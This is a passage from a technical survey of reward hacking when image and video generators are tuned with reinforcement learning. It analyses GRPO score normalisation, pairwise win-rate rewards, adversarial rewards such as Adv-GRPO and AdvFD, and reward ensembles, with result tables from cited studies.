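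Grounding DINO and ORM instead fail by giving the clean and distorted pictures the same score in more than 70% of pairs. When the scores differ, the clean picture usually scores higher. GRPO learns only from score differences within a group, so a tie does not train the generator to avoid the distorted version. The distortion can then spread if it occurs with something the reward does measure, such as an object that is easier to detect.

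The following table suggests that not all of this tuning was reward hacking. It shows Hong and colleagues' results on WISE, a benchmark that tests world knowledge with prompts such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", which should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, scored the pictures, and higher scores are better.

| Reward used for tuning | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 1B | Aesthetics, 7B | Consistency with prompt, 1B | Consistency with prompt, 7B |
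|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.379 | 0.553 | 0.242 | 0.434 |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.612 | 0.653 | 0.296 | 0.416 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.517 | 0.440 | 0.544 | 0.291 | 0.445 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.580 | 0.506 | 0.598 | 0.321 | 0.442 |

Every reward improved the small model on all three measures, despite the distortions. The large model started out much better, and HPSv2 made it prettier but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. This is probably because a weak generator can raise its HPSv2 score by fixing real faults, whereas a stronger one has fewer to fix and gains more from saturated colours. ORM also improved the large model on all three measures, so a reward that overlooks most artifacts can still be useful. GPT-4o's judgments are also a proxy and may miss some of the distortions that Hong and colleagues saw.

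### Rewards for lettering and counting

The first section showed that tuning on text accuracy without a KL penalty lowered four measures of general quality. He and colleagues repeated this experiment with the same base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and also measured other abilities. After 600 updates, text accuracy had risen from 0.58 to 0.93, but the pictures were noisy, with blurred backgrounds and visible artifacts. HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2, fell from 9.70 to 8.11. The generator also got worse at composing scenes, and its GenEval accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

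When Liu and colleagues tuned on the GenEval reward without a KL penalty, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95, but the DeQA image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77. Tuning on text rendering lowered DeQA less, to 3.66. With a KL penalty, the GenEval run reached the same accuracy and DeQA stayed at 4.01.

A legible sign gets the maximum score whatever the background, so the generator can drift toward noise and blur without losing reward. It will drift faster if the software finds such pictures even slightly easier to read.

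Tuning on a preference model reduces general quality less, at least according to other preference models. Li and colleagues used Flow-Map GRPO to tune two generators that make pictures in a few steps. A text reward had mixed effects on five general scores. Using PickScore as the reward raised all five for one generator and four for the other, although PickScore was itself one of the five.

The other preference scores may rise partly because they share PickScore's biases. Liu and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains why their quality measures did not fall when they tuned on PickScore without a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues' model, tuned on HPSv2, is a clearer case. Its pictures were over-saturated, yet they scored higher than the base model's on PickScore, ImageReward, UnifiedReward and the aesthetic score.

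### ImageReward on ImageNet categories

In their work on distribution-level rewards, Li and colleagues also tuned SiT on ImageReward for comparison. SiT takes a category label instead of a prompt, so they gave ImageReward the prompt "an image of [category]". They trained until the reward stopped rising. FID rose from 8.30 to 34.26, strange rainbow patterns appeared in the images, and images generated from different starting noise varied much less.

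Some of the increase in FID would have occurred without any hacking. ImageNet consists largely of ordinary photographs, while ImageReward learned from annotators' preferences among pictures that people had requested from generators, often with detailed instructions about style. A generator that learned those preferences perfectly would move away from ImageNet, which would raise FID. But the preferences do not explain rainbow patterns across unrelated categories. ImageReward had scored the clean picture higher in about two thirds of Hong and colleagues' pairs, more often than any other model in the table. Evidently, recognizing common artifacts in existing pictures does not protect a reward model against new ones that appear during tuning.

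Li and colleagues show this result with sample images and a single FID value. The samples show both the rainbow patterns and the lost variety, but this evidence can't separate their effects.

### Why variety falls even with an accurate scorer

A per-image reward can reduce variety even when it scores every image correctly. Suppose a prompt allows three styles, and 40% of people like photographs best, 35% paintings and 25% sketches. A perfect scorer gives each picture a reward equal to the share of people who like its style best. The base model produces each style a third of the time. The table compares the base model with the two ideal results of tuning, using the first section's formula for the KL penalty.

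| Generator | Photographs | Paintings | Sketches | Average reward | Chance that four pictures include a given person's favourite style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.33 | 80% |
| Tuned with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) | 70.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 0.38 | 68% |
| Tuned without a penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.40 | 40% |

With the base model, the chance that four pictures all miss a person's favourite style is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. After tuning without a penalty, everyone who prefers paintings or sketches gets four photographs. The average reward rises from 0.33 to 0.40, but the chance that a person finds their favourite style falls from about 80% to 40%. A more accurate scorer would not help, because the reward for each picture is already correct and the loss appears only across several pictures.

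Even if 34% of people preferred photographs and 33% preferred each of the other two styles, the best policy without a penalty would still be to produce only photographs.

Without a KL penalty, Liu and colleagues' PickScore run converged on one style. The quality scores did not reveal this problem, since the aesthetic score rose from the base model's 5.39 to 6.15 and ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.24. AdaNAT's images were also less varied when ImageReward was the reward.

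Tuning can reduce variety even when the reward checks a specific requirement, although such rewards should in theory allow more variety, since a sign with the correct text gets full marks in any style. He and colleagues measured variety as the average distance between the feature vectors of pictures for the same prompt, and found that it fell by 17% after tuning on text and by 29% after tuning on GenEval. Some styles probably make text and objects easier to recognize, which would push the generator toward those styles, as a reward that favours a popular style does. The plain, object-centred scenes in Hong and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this.

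### How GRPO magnifies small gaps

GRPO can make a slight bias in the reward model much more harmful, because it divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale of the differences. Four images scoring 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if the gaps were hundreds of times larger.

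Suppose a biased scorer adds 0.002 to the score of any over-saturated picture. In a group with scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, the standard deviation is about 0.056, so the bonus is worth only about 0.04 units of advantage. But if four equally good pictures would each score 0.302 without the bonus, and one of them is over-saturated, that one scores 0.304. The bonus then determines the whole update, giving the over-saturated picture an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each.

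Similar pictures for the same prompt often get nearly identical scores. Tuning divides the update by the standard deviation of those scores, which magnifies the small gaps between them. Wang and colleagues call this an *illusory advantage*. In their experiments, all eight pictures in a group also started from the same noise, which probably made their scores even closer. The effect may grow during tuning, because the pictures in a group become more alike as the generator loses variety.

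With HPSv2 as the reward, image quality collapsed around update 160 while the score kept rising. With UnifiedReward, quality declined more gradually. Wang and colleagues point out that HPSv2's scores are closer together within a group, as their explanation predicts. But the two reward models differ in many other ways, including training data and biases, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own.

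He and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by its standard deviation. With the text reward, accuracy after 600 updates was almost unchanged, at 0.92 instead of 0.93. The aesthetic score recovered about half of what it had lost, ImageReward about a third and HPSv3 about an eighth, but all three stayed below the base model's level. Slower learning does not explain the recovery, because the generator learned to write text about as well. Magnification therefore seems to cause some of the damage. The most obvious cause of the rest is that the reward depends only on lettering.

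When He and colleagues also added a small KL penalty, HPSv3, ImageReward and the aesthetic score all returned to the base model's level or slightly above it. But the penalty slowed progress on the task, and text accuracy reached only 0.86 in the same 600 updates.

### Comparing pictures in pairs

Wang and colleagues propose replacing scores with comparisons. Their method, Pref-GRPO, uses a vision-language model, UnifiedReward-Think, to pick the better picture in every pair from a group. A picture's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of eight, a picture that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or 0.71. GRPO then converts the win rates to advantages in the usual way.

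The table compares versions of FLUX.1-dev that Wang and colleagues tuned on different rewards. UniGenBench, which they introduced in the same paper, uses the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether a picture meets the requirements in its prompt. Higher is better in every column.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
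| None (base model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 3.09 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO scored best on every measure, and its pictures showed neither the over-saturation nor the dark style. It also tolerated some errors. When Wang and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the comparisons during training, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92.

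Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the wider spread of win rates, which run from 0 to 1. But GRPO divides by that spread too. If the comparisons among four pictures form a consistent ranking, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. These are the same advantages as in the example with scores a thousandth apart, so a group of nearly identical pictures still produces a full-strength update.

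Win rates limit the benefit of an unusually high score. Suppose four pictures score 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.340, and the last exploits a flaw in the reward model. With ordinary scores, the outlier gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three advantages are negative. Win rates lower the outlier's advantage to 1.34 and raise the second-best picture's from −0.52 to 0.45. In a group of eight, the highest possible advantage falls from 2.65 to 1.53. But win rates also ignore the size of real differences, so a picture far better than the rest gets no more credit than one barely better.

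The fourth row of the table separates this effect from that of the new reward model. Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates by comparing every pair. In their sample pictures, the drift toward darkness was much weaker, which supports their view that changing the objective makes training more stable. But this conversion accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points by which Pref-GRPO beats ordinary UnifiedReward scores on UniGenBench. On GenEval, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, it accounts for between about a sixth and a quarter of the difference. Most of the measured gain therefore comes from using a model that compares pictures directly. If that model had a consistent bias toward saturated colours, the most saturated picture in each group would still have the highest win rate.

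He and colleagues object that the method requires a lot of computation and works only with preference models. The second objection holds only in part, because a developer can turn any numerical score into win rates, as with the converted UnifiedReward scores. The computation grows quickly with group size, since a group of G pictures requires G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for eight pictures and 120 for sixteen. In Wang and colleagues' tests, computing rewards for each update took 7 seconds instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 instead of 5 with groups of sixteen.

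The evidence that Pref-GRPO avoids reward hacking also relies heavily on other models. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini's judgments matched the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time, but this test concerned whether pictures met the requirements in their prompts. For image quality, they relied on sample pictures and four automatic scores, all of which were also higher for the over-saturated HPSv2 model than for the base model.

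## Rewards that are trained against the generator

Pref-GRPO replaces scores with comparisons, but the model that makes the comparisons stays fixed, so any bias it has lasts for the whole tuning run. An *adversarial reward* is a reward model that developers keep training while they tune the generator. It learns to tell the generator's current images from a set of reference images, such as photographs, and gives high scores to images that resemble the reference set. If the generator starts to over-saturate its colours, the reward model learns to treat this as a sign of a generated image and gives over-saturated images lower scores.

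The idea comes from GANs, in which the discriminator D gives each image a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the discriminator to make the following sum large and the generator to make it small:

average of log D(x) over reference images + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated images

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p(x) is the probability of image x in the reference distribution and q(x) is its probability under the generator.

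This formula makes the reward sensitive to variety, even though it scores one image at a time. Suppose the reference images are photographs, paintings and sketches in equal shares, while the generator makes 80% photographs and 10% of each other style. If the generated and reference images differ only in these shares, a photograph scores 0.29 and a painting 0.77. The overproduced style gets the lowest reward, whereas a pretrained reward model that preferred photographs would keep rewarding them. Once the shares match, every image scores 0.5.

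The protection disappears if the collapse is complete. A generator that makes only photographs gets a reward of 0.25 for each one, so every advantage in GRPO is zero. A painting would score close to 1, but the generator never produces one, so it never receives that reward.

### From GANs to reinforcement learning

A GAN normally sends the discriminator's gradient back into the generator. This does not work directly for a token-based generator because a choice between discrete tokens has no derivative. *Incorporating Reinforced Adversarial Learning in Autoregressive Image Generation* (Ak, Xu and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the discriminator's score as a reinforcement learning reward.

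The discriminator, a PatchGAN, scores overlapping patches of the image separately. Each token's reward was either the average score or the score of its own patch. On faces at 64 by 64 pixels, the average lowered FID more, from 5.35 to 3.24, compared with 4.10 for patch scores. On bedrooms at 128 by 128 pixels, patch scores lowered it more, from 47.77 to 36.47, compared with 39.86 for the average.

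They also ran a test with training data produced by another token-based model, so they knew the true distribution and could calculate how probable each generated sequence was under it. With the average score as the reward, the negative log-likelihood fell from 7.55 to 7.07, meaning the generated sequences became more probable. A generator that repeated only the most probable sequence would score even better, but such a collapse is unlikely here because the FID against the source's data also fell, from 7.49 to 5.17.

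A reward that keeps changing is hard to learn from. Ak and colleagues found that the discriminator's outputs could shift drastically after an update, so a score that was good before the update could be poor after it. They rescaled the scores to between −1 and 1 before each generator update and trained the discriminator five times as often as the generator. GRPO doesn't need this rescaling because its advantages don't depend on the scale of the scores.

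Fan and Lee (2023), in *Optimizing DDPM Sampling with Shortcut Fine-Tuning*, supplied a theoretical reason to follow such a reward. Their method, SFT-PG, tunes a diffusion model to make good pictures in few steps. In place of a discriminator it uses a critic f, whose scores need not lie between 0 and 1. The distance between the generated and real distributions is the largest gap in average score that any allowed critic can find:

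distance = max over f of (average f on generated images − average f on real images)

Fan and Lee prove, under continuity assumptions, that reinforcement learning follows the gradient that reduces this distance when the reward is the best critic's negated score. The reward changes after every update, but the goal is still to reduce the same distance.

The proof requires a critic that is optimal for the current generator. If the generator moves while the critic stays fixed, the critic can underestimate the true distance, and Fan and Lee show that the possible error grows in proportion to the size of the move. This can lead to reward hacking, as in an example where every real picture has feature value 0, every generated one has value 1, and the critic's slope must be between −1 and 1. The best critic is f(x) = x, so the reward is −x and the distance is 1. If the generator then moves to −5 and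 the critic stays fixed, the reward rises from −1 to 5, but the distance also rises, from 1 to 5. A retrained critic would have reversed the reward as soon as the generator passed 0.

With 10 sampling steps, the tuned models matched or surpassed the image quality of a 1,000-step sampler. Ni and colleagues note that these experiments used fairly simple datasets, including CIFAR and CelebA.

### AdaNAT's adversarial reward

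Ni and colleagues used an adversarial reward to train AdaNAT, the small network that chooses sampling settings for a frozen generator. With r as the reward model, the two sides have these objectives:

- AdaNAT maximizes the average of r(x) over generated images.
- The reward model minimizes the average of log r(x) over generated images plus the average of log(1 − r(x)) over real images.

The second objective pushes r toward 0 on generated images and toward 1 on real ones. As published, it has no minimum, because log r falls without limit as r approaches 0. The standard GAN loss pushes r in the same directions but cannot fall below zero, because it penalizes confident mistakes instead of rewarding ever greater confidence.

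Training alternates between two steps:

1. Generate images with the current settings network, score them with the reward model and update the network with PPO.
2. Draw real images and newly generated ones, and update the reward model to separate them better.

Ni and colleagues repeated this loop 1,000 times, with five gradient updates to each network per loop to keep training stable. The version of AdaNAT that chooses settings separately for each image had failed with FID as the reward, but it trained successfully with the reward model because that model scores individual images.

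The policy trained with an adversarial reward had an FID of 2.86, worse than the 2.56 of the policy trained on FID. Ni and colleagues nevertheless judged its images better and more varied, based only on sample images. The two policies also differed in more than their rewards, since only the FID-trained policy used the same settings for every image.

FID is firmer evidence because the adversarial reward did not include it. A smaller generator that makes images in four steps had an FID of 7.65 with hand-set formulas and 4.54 with AdaNAT. An adversarial reward can therefore substantially improve a score it does not include, at least when the policy controls only a few sampling settings.

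### Adv-GRPO

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, combined an adversarial reward with GRPO to update the generator, Stable Diffusion 3. They released their method, Adv-GRPO, in November 2025, and it later appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026. The reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image, which made eight for each prompt.

One version starts from PickScore, a pretrained preference model. Mao and colleagues noticed that existing reward models give low scores to many high-quality reference images. They therefore compare the average score of the generated images with that of the reference images during tuning. If the generated images score higher, they treat this as a sign of reward hacking and train PickScore to rank the reference images above the generated ones. They update only the last two layers of its image network.

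In the published reward curves, generated images score above the reference images throughout training. If those curves come from the retrained PickScore, the condition for retraining was always met, and retraining never restored the intended order, in which reference images score higher.

A second version replaces the preference model with a frozen DINOv2 and trains a small classifier on its features to separate reference images from generated ones. The classifier scores one feature vector for the whole image and a random selection of vectors for small patches. The reward is 0.7 times the whole-image score plus 0.3 times the average patch score, so it covers both composition and fine detail. The classifier gets ten updates for every update of the generator.

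For text rendering, Mao and colleagues used a fixed combined reward instead of adversarial training. The text-recognition software is not differentiable, so they left it fixed and added a reward for similarity to a reference image, as measured by CLIP. The success of this combination is therefore not evidence for retraining the reward.

Human evaluators compared pairs of images for aesthetics, quality (few distortions) and how well they matched the prompt. The table gives the win rates that Mao and colleagues report in their text. Flow-GRPO is ordinary GRPO tuning with a fixed reward.

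| Reward in Adv-GRPO | Compared with | Criterion | Adv-GRPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained PickScore | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | Quality | 70.0% |
| Retrained PickScore | Base model | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| Text accuracy and CLIP similarity (fixed) | Flow-GRPO on text accuracy | Aesthetics | 85.3% |
| Text accuracy and CLIP similarity (fixed) | Base model | Match to prompt | 77.6% |
| DINOv2 classifier | Base model | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
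| DINOv2 classifier | Flow-GRPO on DINO similarity | Quality | 66.3% |
| DINOv2 classifier | Flow-GRPO on DINO similarity | Aesthetics | 75.2% |
| DINOv2 classifier | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | Quality | 93.5% |

The paper is inconsistent about the size of this evaluation. The main text gives 12,000 judgments, which would require all 12 evaluators to judge all 100 prompts in each of ten comparisons, but the appendix gives three evaluators per pair, or 300 judgments per comparison. The introduction also calls the 70.0% in the first row a win rate for aesthetics. The preferences in the table are still probably real, because chance would rarely produce a win rate above 60% even if each of the 100 prompts counted as only one independent observation.

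The first row is the best evidence that retraining reduces reward hacking. Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO ended with almost the same PickScore (22.78 and 22.82, up from 21.70), yet evaluators clearly preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality. But they still rated its image quality below the untuned base model's, so retraining did not eliminate the problem. The DINOv2 version beat the base model on all three criteria, and it beat the PickScore-tuned model by a much wider margin than the retrained PickScore version did. Retraining two layers of a biased scorer evidently leaves much of the bias in place.

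The comparison with DINO similarity comes closest to testing a trained reward against a fixed one. Both rewards use DINO features and reference images, but the fixed reward measures how similar each generated image is to a reference, while the trained reward is a classifier that learns to distinguish generated images from reference images. The trained reward did better on both criteria, although part of its advantage may come from using a classifier instead of a similarity score.

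The DINOv2 version also improved automatic scores outside its reward. When Mao and colleagues tuned on the corresponding prompts, text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and the GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69. Tuning directly for text accuracy raised it to 0.91, so an adversarial reward is a weak substitute for a specific one when a developer needs one particular skill.

Fine-tuning the generator directly on the reference images is simpler, but evaluators preferred the DINOv2 version more than 70% of the time for both aesthetics and quality. The DINOv2 version also needs few reference images. With only 200, average DINO similarity to the references rose from 0.592 to 0.621, the same as with the full set.

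Mao and colleagues present the adversarial reward as an alternative to the KL penalty, which they consider fragile. In their tests, Flow-GRPO with the penalty reached a PickScore of only 21.84 and a text accuracy of 0.80. When Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, added the penalty, PickScore fell by only 0.1 points and text accuracy by only 0.01. Mao and colleagues may have used too strong a penalty or too short a run, so their comparison probably makes the KL penalty look worse than it is.

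### AdvFD: retraining the feature extractor

Gao and colleagues applied the same principle to the Fréchet distance after finding Fréchet hacking in generators tuned on fixed feature extractors. Their method, AdvFD, trains the feature extractor against the generator. It uses gradient descent, not reinforcement learning. Unlike a discriminator, which scores each image, AdvFD compares the sets of generated and real images by the means and covariances of their features.

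The generator starts with the FD-loss objective on three fixed extractors: Inception, MAE and SigLIP. AdvFD adds a trainable copy of Inception and alternates between two steps:

- In the G-step, all the extractors stay fixed, and the generator changes to reduce the three fixed Fréchet distances plus a weighted distance in the trainable extractor's features.
- In the D-step, the generator stays fixed, and the trainable extractor changes to increase the distance between real and generated images.

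The D-step adjusts the extractor toward features in which the generator's remaining errors are large, and the next G-steps reduce those errors. In the one-feature case used earlier, suppose the feature has the same mean and standard deviation on generated and real images, so the distance is zero, but some generated images contain a faint grid pattern that doesn't affect the feature. Changing the extractor can make the feature respond to the grid, which makes the distance positive.

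The extractor can also raise the distance without finding any error. Multiplying its features by a constant c multiplies the means by c and the covariances by c², so the Fréchet distance is multiplied by c². In the example from the first section, the real feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the generated one has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the distance is 1.25. Multiplying the feature by 10 gives means of 0 and 10 and standard deviations of 10 and 5. The distance becomes 10² + 5² = 125, although the images are the same and the extractor separates them no better.

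Gao and colleagues prevent this by *whitening* the features, which gives the real features a mean of zero and approximately the identity matrix as their covariance:

whitened feature = (feature − μ_r)(Σ_r + εI)^(−½)

With a single feature and ε = 0, whitening subtracts the real mean and divides by the real standard deviation. After the tenfold scaling, the real standard deviation is 10, so dividing by it returns the distance to 1.25. The constant ε is set to 0.001 to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. In practice, the correction is approximate because AdvFD estimates the real statistics with a running average, which lags behind changes in the extractor.

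Whitening also changes which errors matter. Features with a wide spread normally dominate the Fréchet distance. After whitening, a shift of one standard deviation adds about 1 to the distance however much the feature varies, which can expose faint but consistent errors. The constant ε limits this effect for features that hardly vary. If a feature's standard deviation across real images is 0.01, a one-standard-deviation shift adds only 0.09.

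The next table compares AdvFD with FD-loss on the same three fixed extractors. FDr3 is the held-out measure, and lower is better throughout.

| Generator | FID, FD-loss | FID, AdvFD | FDr3, FD-loss | FDr3, AdvFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | 0.77 | 0.73 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H | 0.75 | 0.72 | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF-L | 0.78 | 0.77 | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| pMF-H | 0.77 | 0.74 | 2.69 | 2.50 |

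For the JiT models, FDr3 fell by 29% to 41%. For pMF-L and pMF-H it fell by only 6% and 7%, and the drop in pMF-L's FID is about the size that Dufour and colleagues treat as inconclusive. One likely reason for the smaller drops is that FD-loss had already brought the pMF models closer to real images, whose FDr3 is 1. Gao and colleagues also gave the adversarial term half as much weight for pMF as for JiT and used a generator learning rate ten times lower.

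The average ratio for the three optimized extractors is 2 × FDr6 − FDr3. For JiT-L, it fell by about 20%, while the held-out average fell by 41%, as expected if AdvFD corrected errors that the fixed extractors miss. For JiT-B, both averages fell by about 30%. For pMF-L, the optimized average fell by 17%, about three times as much as the held-out average. The benefit outside the training objective therefore depends on the generator.

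### Which part of AdvFD helps?

Gao and colleagues changed or replaced parts of the method on JiT-B. The middle column gives the average for the three optimized extractors, calculated as above.

| Method | FID | Average ratio, optimized extractors | FDr3 (held-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss alone | 1.00 | 2.6 | 8.45 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 1.8 | 6.03 |
| AdvFD without whitening | 10.69 | 76.5 | 40.54 |
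| AdvFD with whitening on the fixed extractors only | 13.49 | 35.0 | 21.66 |
| AdvFD with the extra extractor frozen | 1.62 | 13.3 | 8.71 |
| FD-loss with a PatchGAN discriminator | 0.90 | 2.2 | 8.90 |
| FD-loss with DMD | 1.77 | 5.1 | 6.75 |

Without whitening, training collapsed and the images degraded severely. The size of the trainable extractor's features grew by several orders of magnitude, as expected from the scaling argument.

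Gao and colleagues found that adding a PatchGAN, the kind of discriminator Ak and colleagues had used, improved FID and the other optimized distances but made the held-out average slightly worse. So training a discriminator against the generator does not always stop the generator from overfitting its fixed rewards. Gao and colleagues report only one PatchGAN configuration, and a better-tuned one might have helped.

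DMD, a distillation method that also trains a critic alongside the generator, improved FDr3 but raised FID from 1.00 to 1.77. Gao and colleagues describe its benefit as limited, though its FDr3 improvement was about 70% as large as AdvFD's. A developer who trusted the held-out extractors more than Inception might accept the higher FID.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the extra extractor has to be trained to help by keeping it in the objective but freezing it. The frozen version did worse than FD-loss alone on all three measures, while the trainable version did better. AdvFD's improvement therefore can't be explained merely by the additional extractor or computation.

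The frozen run looks like a failure of optimization, not evidence that a fixed extractor leads to more reward hacking. Its average for the optimized extractors rose fivefold, while its held-out average hardly changed. Even FID got worse, although Inception now appeared twice in the objective. Perhaps the whitened distance conflicted with the ordinary ones. A developer would see this failure in the training objective.

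The trainable extractor worked best when it started from Inception's pretrained weights, even though a fixed Inception is easy to exploit. Starting the same network from random weights gave a worse FDr3 of 7.63, and trainable versions of SigLIP and MAE reached about 7.4. Gao and colleagues suggest that Inception is more sensitive to fine texture and local artifacts, and that a random network first has to learn basic visual features. They had only enough memory to adapt a small part of SigLIP and MAE, which may also explain why those two did worse.

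All these results are for ImageNet images at 256 by 256 pixels, and Gao and colleagues report no human ratings. The held-out extractors and the sample images suggest fewer artifacts, but both are weaker evidence than the human comparisons in the Adv-GRPO study.

### Instability

Retraining can itself cause a collapse. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a video generator tuned by sending the reward's gradient back into the network rather than by GRPO. With a fixed reward model, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while a score for the amount of movement in the videos fell from 68 to 28.

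They then retrained the reward model on the generator's current output but did nothing else to hold the generator near real videos. The average of six automatic quality scores at first rose from 81.4 for the base model to 83.6 at step 300. By step 750, however, it had fallen to 73.4, and the movement score had dropped from 89.7 to 19.4. Evaluating the model only at step 300 would have missed this collapse. With a higher learning rate, the collapse came by step 450.

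To restrain the generator, the full CoRe method also gives it no extra reward for scoring higher than a matched real video, uses a separate term to pull its features toward those of real videos, and continues training on the original pretraining loss. At step 600, the average score was 84.1. The whole gain over the base model came from more movement, since the combined total of the other five scores fell slightly. Image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4.

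GRPO can also magnify noise in the discriminator's scores into full-strength updates. This can happen when all the scores in a group are nearly equal, because the remaining differences may be mostly noise. Scores are all near 0 when the discriminator is much better than the generator, and they approach 0.5 when the generator matches the reference images. A generator that has reached its target therefore keeps changing at random unless a KL penalty or a falling learning rate restrains it. CoRe's generator has less of this problem because the main reward term stops driving updates once a generated video scores as high as the matched real one.

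The balance between the two sides also needs tuning. AdvFD works best on JiT-B when the adversarial distance has a weight of 0.10. At 0.20, FDr6 is 5.46, almost the same as the 5.53 with FD-loss alone. Gao and colleagues also delay the adversarial term for 1,000 steps, phase it in over another 4,000, and update the extractor only every second step.

### Discriminators and irrelevant cues

A discriminator only has to separate two sets of images, and the easiest difference to detect may have nothing to do with quality. For example, if all the reference images had passed through one image decoder and all the generated ones through another, the discriminator could separate them by the faint traces the decoders left. The generator would then be rewarded for imitating an invisible trace and not penalized for a misshapen hand. Su and colleagues warn that a discriminator trained only on real and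 generated examples learns realness instead of quality.

Their remedy is to include real videos with defects, such as unstable motion, and require the reward model to rank good real videos above both these and generated videos. Looking real is then not enough to earn the highest score, and the reward model keeps learning about quality even when generated videos become hard to distinguish from real ones. This requires labels for defects, which a plain adversarial reward does not need.

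Ak and colleagues removed one such cue by passing the real images through the same encoder and decoder as the generated ones before they reached the discriminator. *AdvDMD* (2026), which extends Adv-GRPO to generators that need only a few steps, first adds noise to both sets of images. The noise should hide faint traces and leave larger shapes visible, but it also hides small defects. In Adv-GRPO, all the reference images come from Qwen-Image and all the generated ones from Stable Diffusion 3, so the discriminator could learn to recognize Qwen-Image's typical colours or textures. The human evaluators' preferences suggest that it learned more than those colours and textures.

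An adversarial reward is fixed between updates, so the generator can exploit its flaws during that time. Frequent retraining shortens this period, and Adv-GRPO's ten classifier updates per generator update leave very little of it. But retraining can correct only flaws that the reward model can represent. The DINOv2 classifier, for instance, uses frozen features, so if a distortion barely changes those features, further training will not make the classifier penalize it much.

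### The reference images define quality

A discriminator penalizes any systematic difference from the reference images, even when the generated images are better. If the reference set consists of another generator's output, as in Adv-GRPO, that generator's tendencies and errors become part of the target. A generator trained against ImageNet photographs, the references for AdvFD and for AdaNAT's ImageNet models, would learn to reproduce cluttered backgrounds and ordinary lighting along with realistic anatomy.

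When Mao and colleagues replaced the reference images with anime pictures and then with science-fiction scenes, the same method moved Stable Diffusion 3 toward each style. This is useful for a developer who wants a particular look, and collecting a few hundred examples is easier than training a preference model. Developers who want better images in general need to choose reference images as carefully as they would design a reward.

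The reference set also determines how much variety the reward can preserve. If it contains only polished portraits with blurred backgrounds, the discriminator will penalize every other kind of portrait. The DINOv2 classifier in Adv-GRPO does not receive the prompt, so it compares each image with the reference set as a whole. It could fail to penalize a generator that produces nearly the same image every time for a given prompt, as long as the images for different prompts together resemble the reference set. The human evaluators compared single images for aesthetics, quality and match to the prompt, so their results do not show whether this happened.

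## Combining several rewards and distrusting their disagreements

Instead of retraining one reward, developers can also combine several fixed reward models or feature extractors into a single reward, called a *reward ensemble*. A flaw in one member then matters less if the others give the flawed picture a low score. Suppose each of three reward models gives a high score to one distorted picture in ten. If their errors are independent, only one distorted picture in a thousand gets a high score from all three. If they all make the same errors, it is still one in ten. An ensemble therefore doesn't remove the errors its members share, and a long tuning run can still find pictures that exploit them.

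### Mean, minimum and other rules

The protection also depends on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose three reward models give image A scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and all give image B 0.6.

| Rule | Image A | Image B | Preferred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.60 | A |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | B |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 0.44 | 0.60 | B |

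Whether to use the minimum or the mean depends on why the third model gave image A a low score. The minimum is right if A is over-saturated and only the third model penalizes this, but the mean is right if A is a good painting and the third model is an object detector that works badly on paintings.

Averaging rewards fails when most of them share a bias. It also fails when one reward varies much more than the others, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group of images generated from the same prompt. If text accuracy varies by 0.5 within a group and HPSv2 by 0.02, averaging them has almost the same effect as using text accuracy alone.

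Taking the minimum fails when one reward model is noisy or wrong, because that model then determines the reward. The scores must also be on a common scale. HPSv2 scores are often around 0.3, while a detector's scores can reach 1, so the minimum of the two is usually the HPSv2 score.

Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean penalizes disagreement in either direction. If one full standard deviation is subtracted, an image that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 gets a combined score of 0.56, which is lower than image B's, even though none of its individual scores is lower than B's.

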